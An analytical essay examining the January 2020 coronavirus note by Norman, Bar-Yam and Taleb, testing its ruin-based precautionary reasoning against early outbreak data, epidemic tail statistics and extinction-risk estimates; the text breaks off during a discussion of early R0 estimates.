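# The January 2020 Coronavirus Note by Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb as a Test of Ruin-Based Reasoning

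## What did the January 2020 note say, and what was known when it appeared?

On 26 January 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb published a two-page note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, urging policy-makers to restrict people's movement immediately in response to a new coronavirus spreading from the Chinese city of Wuhan. The virus was later named SARS-CoV-2, and the disease it causes COVID-19. The note's argument rests on the idea of ruin, a loss from which a system can never recover. The clearest example is human extinction. The authors argued that a society that keeps exposing itself to such losses will eventually suffer one, so it should refuse the exposure regardless of what a cost-benefit analysis might favour.

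None of the three was an epidemiologist. Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam worked at the New England Complex Systems Institute, which studies systems with many interacting parts. Bar-Yam, a physicist, was its president and Norman was a postdoctoral researcher, according to Meijer's *Taleb* (2020), an admiring essay by a finance blogger. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a professor of risk engineering at New York University, had become famous with *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare, unforeseen events with major consequences. On the note, he also listed an affiliation with the hedge fund Universa Investments.

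The note is dated 26 January. In *The UK's coronavirus policy may sound scientific. It isn't*, published in the Guardian two months later, Taleb and Bar-Yam gave the date as 25 January, when the virus had reportedly infected fewer than 2,000 people and killed fewer than 60. The one-day difference matters because the number of known cases grew by half between those two days.

### The outbreak that weekend

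The World Health Organization (WHO) published a count of cases and deaths every day. Its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for Saturday 25 January listed 1,320 confirmed cases and 41 deaths worldwide. On Sunday WHO counted 2,014 cases and 56 deaths. Only 29 of those cases were outside China, in ten countries, and 26 of the 29 patients had travelled from Wuhan. By Tuesday the count had reached 4,593 cases and 106 deaths.

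Better testing accounted for some of that rise, according to *Risk assessment* (2020), which the European Union's disease-control agency, ECDC, issued on the same Sunday as the note. Confirmed cases were also only a part of all infections. *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), a comment published on 23 January by the London policy institute Chatham House, compares about 500 confirmed cases with an estimate of 1,700 from a model at Imperial College London. Much of the comment lists what nobody yet knew: how deadly the disease was, precisely how it spread, and whether it would keep spreading between people. China's health minister said on the weekend the note appeared that people without symptoms could pass the virus on. Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was asked about this on the Monday and said the agency had no clear evidence of it, according to CDC's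 *Transcript of 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Update* (2020).

The spread of such an outbreak depends heavily on the reproduction number, or R0, which is the average number of people one case infects where nobody is immune. The outbreak grows exponentially if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one. On 23 January, the committee that advises WHO on emergencies heard a preliminary estimate of 1.4 to 2.5, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). Messonnier put most estimates between 1.5 and 3, compared with 12 to 18 for measles. Small differences in R0 compound with each round of infection. If nothing interrupts a chain that starts with one case, the tenth round contains about 29 people at an R0 of 1.4 and about 9,500 at 2.5.

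Severity was just as hard to estimate. The case fatality rate divides deaths by confirmed cases. PAHO's *Epidemiological Update* (2020), from WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports 80 deaths among 2,801 cases on 27 January, or 2.9%. The WHO committee's statement of 23 January gives 4%, although the figures printed beside it, 17 deaths among 557 cases, work out to 3.1%. The infection fatality rate divides deaths by all infections, including undetected ones. If nine in ten infections had gone undetected, the 2.9% would fall to 0.29%. But some of the patients already counted would die later, which would raise the figure. In late January nobody could say what the net effect of these two corrections would be.

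### The argument, in the order the authors make it

Norman and colleagues start by calling the outbreak an extreme "fat-tailed process". A distribution has a fat tail when rare extreme events account for much or most of the total. Pandemic deaths are distributed this way because a few great plagues killed more people than all the small outbreaks combined, whereas even the tallest person barely changes the average height of a thousand people.

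Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) give the exact definition in a later paper, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. A variable is fat-tailed when the probability of exceeding a size *x* falls roughly as *x* to the power −α. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. At α = 1, doubling the size only halves the probability. At that value or below, the theoretical average is not finite, so collecting more data never gives a stable estimate of it. The paper cites an estimate of α for pandemic deaths that is below 1, and calculates that even at a milder α of about 1.13, an analyst would need about 10<sup>14</sup> observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

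This matters for cost-benefit analysis, which weighs each option's harms and benefits by their probabilities. The method needs an average harm, and Taleb and colleagues conclude that it fails where no stable average exists. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. No pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, and an analyst can still compare policies under a range of bad cases. But the statistics do give reason to distrust a result based on a single best guess.

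The note moves quickly from fat tails to ruin. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb invoke the "non-naive" precautionary principle, which they and two co-authors had set out in 2014 with genetically modified crops as the main application. The principle requires near-certainty of safety, but only where harm could be systemic and irreversible. In such cases, they write, "traditional cost-benefit analyses must not be used". They argue that humanity, unlike an individual with a limited life, may not take such risks repeatedly, because its chance of surviving them all eventually falls to zero. They add that these risks "are not ergodic", which means that the average result across many gamblers does not describe what happens over time to one gambler who can go bust.

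Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb concede in the middle of this passage that humanity has "a very high probability" of surviving any single event of this kind, a point readers have often missed. The extinction they call certain comes at the end of an indefinite series of pandemics, and they did not forecast it for the one beginning in Wuhan. *The Decline and Fall of Nassim Taleb*, a post on the blog Hennessy's View, nevertheless describes the note as a prediction that the coronavirus "could wipe out all of humanity" and declares that later science proved it wrong. The blogger relied on a magazine passage that quotes the words about eventual extinction without the concession. Still, the note made this mistake easy, because a "very high" probability of survival leaves some chance of extinction, the note gives no number for that chance, and it refers to "irreversible catastrophe" elsewhere on the same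 page.

Nearly all the claims under the next heading, "Naive Empiricism", are that the published figures understate the danger. According to the note, estimates of how fast the disease would spread were based on history, when people travelled far less than they do now. The note attributes low estimates of R0 to superspreaders. If most patients infect nobody and a few infect dozens, an early sample will usually miss the few. Mortality figures were also too low, the note argues, because deaths lag behind the detection of cases. It does not mention undetected infections, which make mortality rates look higher than they are.

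The claim in the note that comes closest to prophecy goes well beyond the coronavirus. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb write that, with growing transport, the world is close to conditions "in which extinction becomes certain", both because disease spreads faster and because worse pathogens gain an advantage. For this they cite a 2006 paper, co-written by Bar-Yam, on a mathematical model of predators and prey, which is thin support for a claim about the human species.

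Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb then turn to uncertainty. Nobody knew whether people without symptoms could infect others. If they could, temperature checks at airports would miss them. The note says that practically all such uncertainty makes the problem "potentially worse, not better", because epidemics are "convex to uncertainty". To see what convexity means, suppose the two R0 figures above, 1.4 and 2.5, are equally likely. A single case then leads to an average of about 4,800 infections in the tenth round. If R0 were known to be 1.95, the midpoint, the tenth round would contain about 800. Uncertainty makes the expected number six times as large, even though the average R0 is the same. In their July paper, Taleb and colleagues state the general rule that errors in growth rates lead, on balance, to higher expected casualties.

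Finally, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb criticize fatalism. They argue that health authorities commonly accept an epidemic because they believe nothing can be done, when well-chosen extraordinary measures can have great leverage. The note names no authority that was reasoning this way in January 2020.

### What the authors asked for, and what they left open

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb mainly call for constraining mobility soon after an outbreak begins, especially while "little is known about the true parameters of the pathogen". They treat this uncertainty as a reason to act sooner. They describe temporarily reducing connectivity as the only approach that still works if estimates about the virus turn out to be wrong. Isolation, contact tracing and monitoring are unreliable, they say, because mass infection quickly overwhelms them. They also say societies need to prune "contact networks" drastically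 through "collective boundaries", changes in social behaviour and community self-monitoring.

An official who wanted to carry this out would have had to supply nearly all the detail. The note gives no deadline for acting and no threshold, such as a number of cases or an R0, for triggering the measures. It does not specify which borders or routes to close, or whether "collective boundaries" run around countries, cities or households. It calls for temporary restrictions but gives no duration or condition for lifting them. On their drawbacks, it states only that reduced mobility "will cost something in the short term", while failure to reduce it "will eventually cost everything", if not in this event then in a future one. It does not mention masks, tests or hospital capacity. Bar-Yam gave a duration on 23 March, when he called in USA Today for a five-week national lockdown, as Meijer recounts.

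This vagueness makes the advice hard to evaluate. Suspending flights from one province and closing every national border would both fit the wording, but they differ enormously in cost and probably in effect.

### What officials were advising

WHO's emergency committee had met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the outbreak was a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, WHO's highest level of alarm. Several members thought it was too early to declare one. On 30 January, with 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries, the committee agreed that the outbreak qualified, and the Director-General declared the emergency. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), members believed that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread", provided that countries detected cases early, isolated and treated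 them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing in proportion to the risk.

WHO's advice on travel was the opposite of the note's. The committee did not recommend "any travel or trade restriction based on the current information available". A country that still significantly interfered with international traffic had 48 hours to send WHO its public health justification. WHO and the note differed less on tracing and isolation than they appear to, since Norman and colleagues expected those methods to fail under mass infection, which had not yet occurred outside China.

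WHO rated the global risk as high throughout that week. Its daily reports of 23 to 25 January listed the risk as "moderate" by mistake, and WHO corrected the error on the day the note appeared.

American officials sounded calmer. On 27 January Messonnier said that the immediate health risk to the general American public was low because the country had five confirmed cases and no spread in the community. By then CDC was advising against non-essential travel to Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and had screened about 2,400 arriving passengers. The next day CDC's director, Robert Redfield, repeated the assessment at a press conference. Roll Call's *Coronavirus transmission* (2020) reports that all four senior officials there told the public it had no reason to worry. Alex Azar, the health secretary, called the virus a potentially very serious threat and in the same sentence said that Americans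 "should not worry for their own safety", according to MLO's *Officials say most Americans not at risk of coronavirus* (2020).

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control rated the likelihood that a detected case would infect others in the EU as low, provided that hospitals followed proper infection control. If a country found an imported case late and had taken no such measures, the agency rated the risk of community spread as very high. It also expected further global spread and considered the potential impact high.

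Much of this reassurance concerned immediate risk. Officials who called the risk "low" were describing an American's chance of catching the virus that week, and with five US cases that was accurate. Norman and colleagues were asking what might happen later, which those officials said little about.

Specialists were asking the same question. In *A Novel Coronavirus Emerging in China*, a commentary that the New England Journal of Medicine put online in late January, Munster, Koopmans and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody yet knew how easily the virus passed between people. They warned that if it passed efficiently, its apparently lower severity compared with SARS, the coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2003, could allow large-scale spread. They based that warning on virology and did not appeal to ruin. Chatham House's comment also recommended "a precautionary approach while uncertainty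 persists", though it cautioned against overreaction. The note differed from other commentary that weekend in its remedy and in its claim that nobody should weigh the remedy's cost.

### Who read it, and how the authors later described it

The note's documented readers are mostly bloggers and journalists. Meijer reprinted much of it in an April 2020 essay on a finance blog, and another blog, Naked Capitalism, brought the essay to a wider audience. Meijer complained that political leaders had not listened, and the essay names no government that acted on the note. Reporters found that a different January warning, a memo by the trade adviser Peter Navarro, had reached the White House. The New York Times' *Trade Adviser Warned White House in January of Risks of a Pandemic* calls the memo the highest-level alert known to have circulated in the West Wing at the time.

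Taleb and Bar-Yam described the note's advice in sharper terms as the pandemic spread. On 31 March Taleb told Bloomberg Television that the advice had been to "kill it in the egg", as quoted in The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*. He added that governments had refused to spend pennies in January and would now spend trillions. In the Guardian, Taleb and Bar-Yam recalled asking for measures that would have been "of small cost". The July paper with Cirillo repeats the phrase about the egg as a general rule for existential risks.

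The January note does not contain the phrase "kill it in the egg" or the remark about pennies. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb wrote of slowing the flow of contagious people and mitigating systemic risk, which falls short of a plan to eliminate the virus, and they did not estimate the cost. The Currency, a business news site, later ran a piece on Bar-Yam with a headline in which he calls the pandemic predictable. That is hard to reconcile with the note's emphasis on how little anyone knew, though the three could reply that they had foreseen the type of event and not its course. "Kill it in the egg" probably states what they had in mind more plainly and more ambitiously than the note did.

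People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction often argue the same way. They say the possible loss is irreversible, so uncertainty is a reason to hold back, and no benefit can justify the risk. There is no outcome yet to check that argument against, but the coronavirus argument can be checked against what happened in the pandemic.

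## How does the ruin argument work, and did the coronavirus fall under it?

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb make their central argument in one paragraph of the January note and cite an earlier paper for the rest. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the longer version, so a reader can check each step. The three wrote that paper with the philosopher Rupert Read and the mathematician Raphael Douady.

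### How small risks add up

Taleb and colleagues start with a gambler who loses an entire fortune and so cannot bet again. They call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process can enter it but never leave. Even a terrible loss leaves something to rebuild from if it stops short of the barrier.

If each exposure carries the same chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Taleb and colleagues use one in ten thousand as their example of a small risk. A society that accepts such a risk once has a 99.99% chance of surviving it. After 1,000 exposures the chance is about 90%, after 10,000 it is about 37%, and after 50,000 it is below 1%. For any fixed *p* above zero, the chance of survival falls towards zero as exposures increase.

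From this Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They apply the long-run result to a single decision for the sake of consistency. If this one-off risk is reasonable, they argue, so is the next, and people who approve each risk separately never add them up. That is a good warning about habits, but it does not show that a single exposure is as bad as the whole series, since a society can accept one risk and refuse the next.

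The slogan that repeated exposure ends in ruin also depends on how the risk changes. It holds when the risk stays the same, but it fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the chances of ruin at successive exposures, each below 1. The chance of surviving them all is the product (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…, which falls to zero only if the sum *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … grows without limit. If the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time, they add up to 2%, and the chance of survival stays near 98% however many exposures there are.

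Risks that shrink too slowly fall between these cases. If the risks are 1%, then half of 1%, then a third of 1%, and so on, their sum grows without limit, so ruin is certain in the end. Yet the chance of surviving a million exposures is still about 87%.

For pandemics, the condition means that the note's "certain eventual extinction" depends on how the risk changes over time. Vaccines, surveillance and better hospitals reduce it. Norman and colleagues believe that growing travel increases it faster than these measures reduce it. The mathematics of repeated exposure cannot show which effect is larger.

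### Why the authors call the cost infinite

A cost-benefit analyst could accept everything so far, since anyone who cares about future generations has reason to avoid a long series of small extinction risks. Taleb and colleagues rule out cost-benefit analysis with a further step. They measure harm as the level of destruction added up over the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm. They say gains are "necessarily finite", so no gain can make up for any chance of ruin.

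This step fails when every option carries some chance of ruin. A government might have to choose between a policy with a one-in-two chance of extinction and one with a one-in-a-million chance. Half of infinity and a millionth of infinity are both infinite, so by this calculation the two policies are equally bad. The second is obviously better, but we can only show that by comparing the probabilities and leaving out the infinities.

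Refusing a technology may also carry a risk of ruin. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, a blog post that draws on the physicist David Deutsch, Alan Forrester argues that a society that keeps to its present knowledge may be heading for destruction, because that knowledge may contain fatal mistakes. He adds that people should learn to manipulate genes partly to stop something like the Black Death from happening again.

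One way to repair the argument is to rank options by their probability of ruin and ignore everything else. That gives an answer, but it would require a society to accept mass poverty to lower the chance of extinction from one in a billion to one in two billion. A more plausible repair treats the loss as finite but enormous. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin means an expected loss of 100 years. Few benefits are worth that much, but weighing them against such a large loss is still cost-benefit analysis.

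Taleb and colleagues exclude everyday risks from the ruin argument by treating most risks as "practically of probability zero". They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for three billion years, so small variations like these cannot carry a real chance of ending life on it. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause everybody else to do the same, so nobody needs near-certain proof of safety before crossing a road.

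That is a sensible reply about roads, but it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, according to which the infinities come back even when the expected probability is zero, as long as there is some uncertainty around it. If so, hardly any risk is practically zero. Counting a small enough risk as zero would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide how small is small enough, and the argument would then need the estimates it was supposed to do without.

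The reply also makes it harder to apply the ruin argument to the coronavirus. Humans have always lived with infectious disease, and that long record of survival makes natural pandemics look like one of the risks that count as practically zero. To treat them as a threat of ruin, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb need a reason to think the record no longer applies, and the one they give is that people now travel so much more.

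### Which harms count as systemic

Taleb and colleagues sort risks by whether the harm stays local or can spread through the whole system, and by whether its distribution has a thin or a fat tail. They apply the precautionary principle only where harm is both systemic and fat-tailed, and leave everything else to ordinary risk management.

Their two main examples are nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They accept cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power in small quantities because a reactor accident can devastate a region but does not reproduce itself elsewhere. They apply the principle to modified crops because these can cross-breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two, and because a few modified varieties cover very large areas (almost 90% of American corn by 2014). They exempt vaccines, in which they see no systemic risk, and antibiotics as long as their use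 stays local.

This test is appealing in part because it requires no probability estimate. The analyst looks at how a system is connected and asks whether harm could reach all of it. A pandemic clearly could, and the 2014 paper already lists pandemics among its examples of fat-tailed harm in a connected world.

To count as ruin, a harm must not only reach everybody but also destroy what it reaches, beyond any recovery. The viruses that cause common colds reach nearly every human population but don't threaten any of them with extinction. Taleb and colleagues agree, since they reserve the precautionary principle for harm that is both systemic and irreversible. Outside such cases, they write, precaution "is not decisive and can be balanced against other considerations". So if the coronavirus was a severe but survivable disease, their own rule allows the weighing of costs that the note rules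 out.

### From refusing a technology to fighting a virus

As stated in 2014, the precautionary principle required people to leave something alone until its supporters had shown that it was safe. In the 2020 note, Norman and colleagues say the same principle covers conditions "where actions must be taken to reduce risk of ruin".

If every country refuses to plant a modified crop, the risk from that crop disappears, but no government could refuse the coronavirus that way. Travel restrictions could make a disaster less likely but not impossible. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, then any remaining chance of it is infinitely bad too, so the rule could not choose between acting and not acting. The case for acting had to rest on the ordinary claim that restrictions would lower the danger enough to be worthwhile.

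Taleb and colleagues had also warned in 2014 against some of what the note later demanded. They called it "dangerous" to try to prevent harm by additional intervention, because the indirect effects are likely to create the risks people want to avoid. Even a real threat of ruin, they argued, does not justify every preventive measure, and they thought it often wiser to remove the activity that feeds the threat. But they approved of "boundaries, barriers and separations" that keep shocks from spreading.

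Suspending flights fits that approval fairly well. Mass air travel is recent, and stopping it on some routes removes a connection without adding anything new. The note's call to prune contact networks drastically is harder to reconcile with the 2014 paper. Those networks include workplaces, schools and supply chains, and cutting them in many countries at once is itself an intervention in a connected system, with untested side effects. A reader who took the 2014 paper seriously could have supported early travel limits while asking advocates of broader measures to show that they were safe.

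### How fat is the tail of pandemic deaths?

Whether the virus qualified depends partly on how deadly pandemics can become. Three months after the note, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tried to measure this from history in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. They collected data on 72 epidemics that had each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had killed about 133,500 people by their count at the time. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics were far deadlier than the rest. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly two-fifths of all the deaths in the list.

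Cirillo and Taleb ran a simple check, dividing the deaths in the largest epidemic so far by the running total for all epidemics. If the distribution has a finite average, that ratio should shrink towards zero as more events are added. It did not shrink, however many events they included.

The average death toll cannot truly be infinite because the world population is finite. Cirillo and Taleb account for this limit by rescaling the tolls with a formula that barely changes small ones but maps the whole world population, 7.7 billion, to infinity. A toll of 137.5 million becomes about 139 million, while a toll of 99% of humanity becomes about 35 billion. They fit a fat-tailed curve to the rescaled tolls above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, then convert the results back to the real scale.

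The fitted curve corresponds to an α of about 0.62, where α measures how quickly the probability of larger events falls. In the far tail, an epidemic twice as deadly is still about 65% as likely. The estimate is based on the 25 or so epidemics above the threshold and has a wide margin of error. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that with more data the average might turn out to be finite even on the stretched scale.

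After converting back, Taleb and a co-author obtain an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. This supports the note's claim that averages of past events understate the danger. It also weakens the case against cost-benefit analysis, since it provides a rough estimate of the average that such analysis needs.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, doubted that the tail was as fat as they said. He found that a log-normal curve, which is heavily skewed but always has a finite average, fitted the same 72 epidemics well. He then drew 72 artificial epidemics from that curve, and they passed the same graphical checks for an infinite average. With so few events, the checks cannot distinguish a log-normal curve from one with an infinite average. The power law described the data as well as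 the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. Corral also found that the estimate of α rises with the threshold, as expected if the true curve were log-normal.

In their July 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues defended the original estimate against a different criticism, that the dataset selects extreme events. They replied that a study of extremes should select them, and showed that α stays below 1 in random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics. This addresses the worry about missing data but not Corral's objection, which is about the choice of curve.

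The disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem, because on either curve a planner who relies on the historical average will underprepare. Without the population limit, Corral's fitted curve has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, about five times the average in the data.

A second dataset gives a similar tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. To study diseases running their natural course, they stopped at 1945 and left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended. They measured intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's length in years. The tail exponent for intensity was 0.71, close to the figure Cirillo and Taleb found for a different quantity.

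Marani and colleagues also estimated how often such events occur. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.7 people per thousand per year, should now occur about once in 400 years. For one as intense as COVID-19, they used a toll of 3.55 million deaths in 72 weeks and estimated once in 59 years. But governments and individuals had held that toll down. If unchecked spread would have killed eight times as many, as modelling suggested for some countries, an epidemic that intense should occur about once in 209 years. A person who lives to 100 would then have a 38% chance of seeing one.

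This study's historical estimates do not fit easily with the note's claim that growing connectivity keeps making the tail fatter. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic like that of 1918 was more than four times as likely per year then as in 2000–2019, even though travel grew enormously in between. The comparison is an imperfect test, because they assume that the distribution of epidemic intensities keeps the same shape and let only the number of epidemics vary. They expect the danger to rise again. If environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge, the average interval between such epidemics would shrink from 400 years to about 127.

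### The claimed transition to extinction

Fat tails mean that pandemics can be far worse than usual, but they alone are not enough to establish the note's claim that extinction is close to becoming certain. That claim rests on the 2006 model of predators and prey, in which pathogens are the predators and their hosts are the prey.

The model contains hosts, pathogens and empty space. Pathogens spread between neighbouring hosts, kill them, and occasionally mutate into more or less aggressive strains. An aggressive strain expands quickly at first, but then it kills every host within reach and dies out, leaving an empty patch. Distance therefore protects the other hosts from the deadliest strains. Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2003), in *Dynamics and genealogy of strains in spatially extended host pathogen models*, found that this is why strains of intermediate transmissibility dominate, even though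 faster ones have an advantage in the short run.

Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, examined what happens when some infections can spread over long distances. Bar-Yam (2016), in *Transition to extinction*, explains the result for general readers. Long-range links let an aggressive strain find new hosts before it has exhausted the old ones, so deadlier strains survive. As links are added, the host population looks stable up to a critical point, beyond which the pathogens become so aggressive that every host dies, and the pathogens die with them. The change is sudden, so the population's earlier stability gives little warning of it.

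This mechanism gives a reason why a long record of survival might mislead, but the conclusion depends on what the model leaves out. The hosts do nothing to protect themselves. Bar-Yam acknowledges that the analysis ignores how people respond to epidemics, and mentions that airlines cut flights to West Africa during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which may have helped to contain it. Bar-Yam's account also leaves out hosts who recover and become immune, as most people do after most infections. The critical point also shifts with the model's settings, so we can't use the number of real-world flights to tell where humanity stands relative to it until somebody has matched those settings to real diseases.

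Nobody had done that when Bar-Yam wrote the 2016 essay, and he answered "We don't know" to the question of how near the tipping point might be. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb dropped that caution in the January note, and in July Taleb and colleagues cited the 2006 paper for a transition to global extinction "with probability 1". Neither text includes a new measurement to support the stronger claim. Under the model's assumptions, connectivity can lead to extinction, but those assumptions leave out the main defences people have.

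### What the record of human survival implies

We can estimate an upper limit on natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction had been one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they consider a rate that high almost impossible. At one in 87,000 per year, the chance of surviving would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. The same one-in-ten calculation for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives a rate of one in 870,000 per year. These limits cover all natural causes together, including asteroids and volcanoes, so the risk from disease alone must be smaller.

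The record may be biased, because a species that died out early would have left nobody to study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. In the simplest model, it loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science quickly, which the researchers find implausible.

The record also gives a reason not to extend a power law to extinction. If Marani and colleagues' curve is extended to an epidemic that kills fast enough to kill everyone within a year, such an event should occur about once in 16,000 years. At that rate, humans would have had only a three or four in a million chance of surviving 200,000 years. Early humans lived in scattered bands and faced fewer epidemics, so the comparison is loose. Still, the last groups of survivors are probably much harder to kill than the first billion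 victims. A 2025 paper, *Extinction of the human species*, states that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everybody in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Norman and colleagues could object that none of this history included air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limits hold only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they name disease spread by modern travel as a possible exception. They calculate that for natural disease to carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction per year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 under their most optimistic limit. For extinction to be nearly certain, the multiplier would have to be far larger. That is conceivable, but the 2006 model cannot be used to estimate the multiplier.

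Expert guesses of the risk from natural pandemics are also low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median chance of extinction by a natural pandemic before 2100 was 0.05%. It also reports that Toby Ord, who co-wrote the study of survival, puts the chance that a natural pandemic destroys humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years at 0.01%, and the chance for engineered pandemics at 3%. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but the gap between natural and engineered pandemics is very large.

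### Where the coronavirus belonged

The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, for 2020 and 2021, or around one for every 520 people worldwide. *Global health 2050* describes COVID-19 as far deadlier than any of the influenza pandemics and coronavirus outbreaks since 1918. But it killed a small share of the world's population compared with the worst plagues in Cirillo and Taleb's list.

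| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, 541–542 | 62.5 million | 29% |
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 137.5 million | 35% |
| Influenza of 1918–1920 | 58.5 million | 2.5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 14.9 million | 0.2% |

The first three rows use Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates of deaths and population. The older estimates are very rough, and those in their sources for the plague of Justinian range from 25 million to 100 million deaths. But even a plague that killed about a third of humanity did not amount to ruin. In their July paper, Taleb and colleagues praise the Mediterranean ports that were still enforcing quarantines centuries after the Black Death. Humanity had not hit an absorbing barrier, because people survived to learn from the disaster and pass the lesson on.

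Judging the warning only by what happened later would be unfair, because governments acted and the toll would have been higher without their measures. Multiplying 14.9 million deaths by eight, the largest factor that Marani and colleagues mention, gives about 120 million, or 1.5% of humanity. That would have been among the worst events in history, but it would not have been ruin.

The figures available on the weekend of the note support the same conclusion. About 3% of confirmed patients had died. If everybody on Earth had caught the virus and 3% had died, the toll would have been about 230 million. If delays had also hidden two future deaths for every one already counted, it would have approached 700 million. That many deaths could have broken governments and food supplies, and nobody could rule out every kind of lasting collapse. Extinction, though, would have required a different kind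 of virus from the one doctors in Wuhan were describing, since most of their patients were alive.

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb have a good answer to this, because their argument was about the whole series of pandemics. Early in an outbreak, nobody can be sure how severe it will be, so a sensible policy has to cover the worst pandemic in the series. On this view, "ruin" applies to pandemics as a class, even if it did not apply to SARS-CoV-2.

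The evidence that natural pandemics fit the ruin argument is weak. They presumably carry some chance of causing human extinction, and a constant chance would eventually lead to extinction given unlimited time. But at one in 87,000 per year, the highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard as likely for all natural causes, humanity would have an even chance of surviving another 60,000 years. If people halved the annual risk every century from that starting rate, the total risk over all future time would be about 0.2%. The claim that extinction is certain therefore depends on the risk staying near its current level or rising, and the evidence for a rise is a model that leaves out medical care, immunity and airport closures.

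The ruin argument fits engineered pathogens better than natural ones. People have no long record of surviving engineered pathogens, and a designer could combine traits that natural selection tends to keep apart. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb treated the virus in their note as an ordinary natural pathogen with a fat-tailed range of outcomes. For such a virus, the 2014 rule called for strong precaution but also for counting the costs.

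## Which of the note's claims about the virus held up?

Besides its argument about ruin, the note makes several claims about the virus and how to fight it, most of which can be checked against later evidence. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb were right that temperature screening might miss people without symptoms, and that the official estimate of how fast the virus spread was too low. Their account of deaths was incomplete, and their doubts about contact tracing fit the situation in March better than the one in January.

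### How fast the virus spread

Norman and colleagues wrote that estimates of the reproduction number, R0, were "biased downwards". The official estimate that weekend, presented to WHO's emergency committee, was 1.4 to 2.5, which was too low. Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19*, combined 81 studies published up to September 2020 and got an average of 2.66. Some estimates from outside China are much higher. *The reproduction rate of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 different variants*, a literature review, lists values between 3.5 and 6.4 for the United States and eight European countries in March 2020.

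But most researchers were already publishing higher numbers than WHO's. In *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020) collected seven estimates that appeared online between 23 January and 26 January, the date on the note. Their central values ran from about 2.2 to 5.5, and the pooled estimate was 3.0 (95% range 2.1 to 4.6). Dhungel and colleagues found that studies published in January gave the highest values of the whole period, averaging 3.87, compared with 2.04 for those published in August. The clearest fault in the January estimates was overconfidence, since six of Park's seven had narrower margins of error than the pooled estimate.

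To see where these numbers came from, it helps to know that modellers seldom count who infected whom. They usually measure how fast cases grow and convert that rate into R0. In the version Park and colleagues use, the formula is

R0 = (1 + κ*rG*)<sup>1/κ</sup>

where *r* is the growth rate per day, *G* is the average number of days between one infection and the infections it causes, and κ measures how much that gap varies. With *r* = 0.17, *G* = 8.5 and κ = 0.5, R0 comes to 3.0. A longer gap means a higher R0, because there are fewer rounds of infection to account for the same growth.

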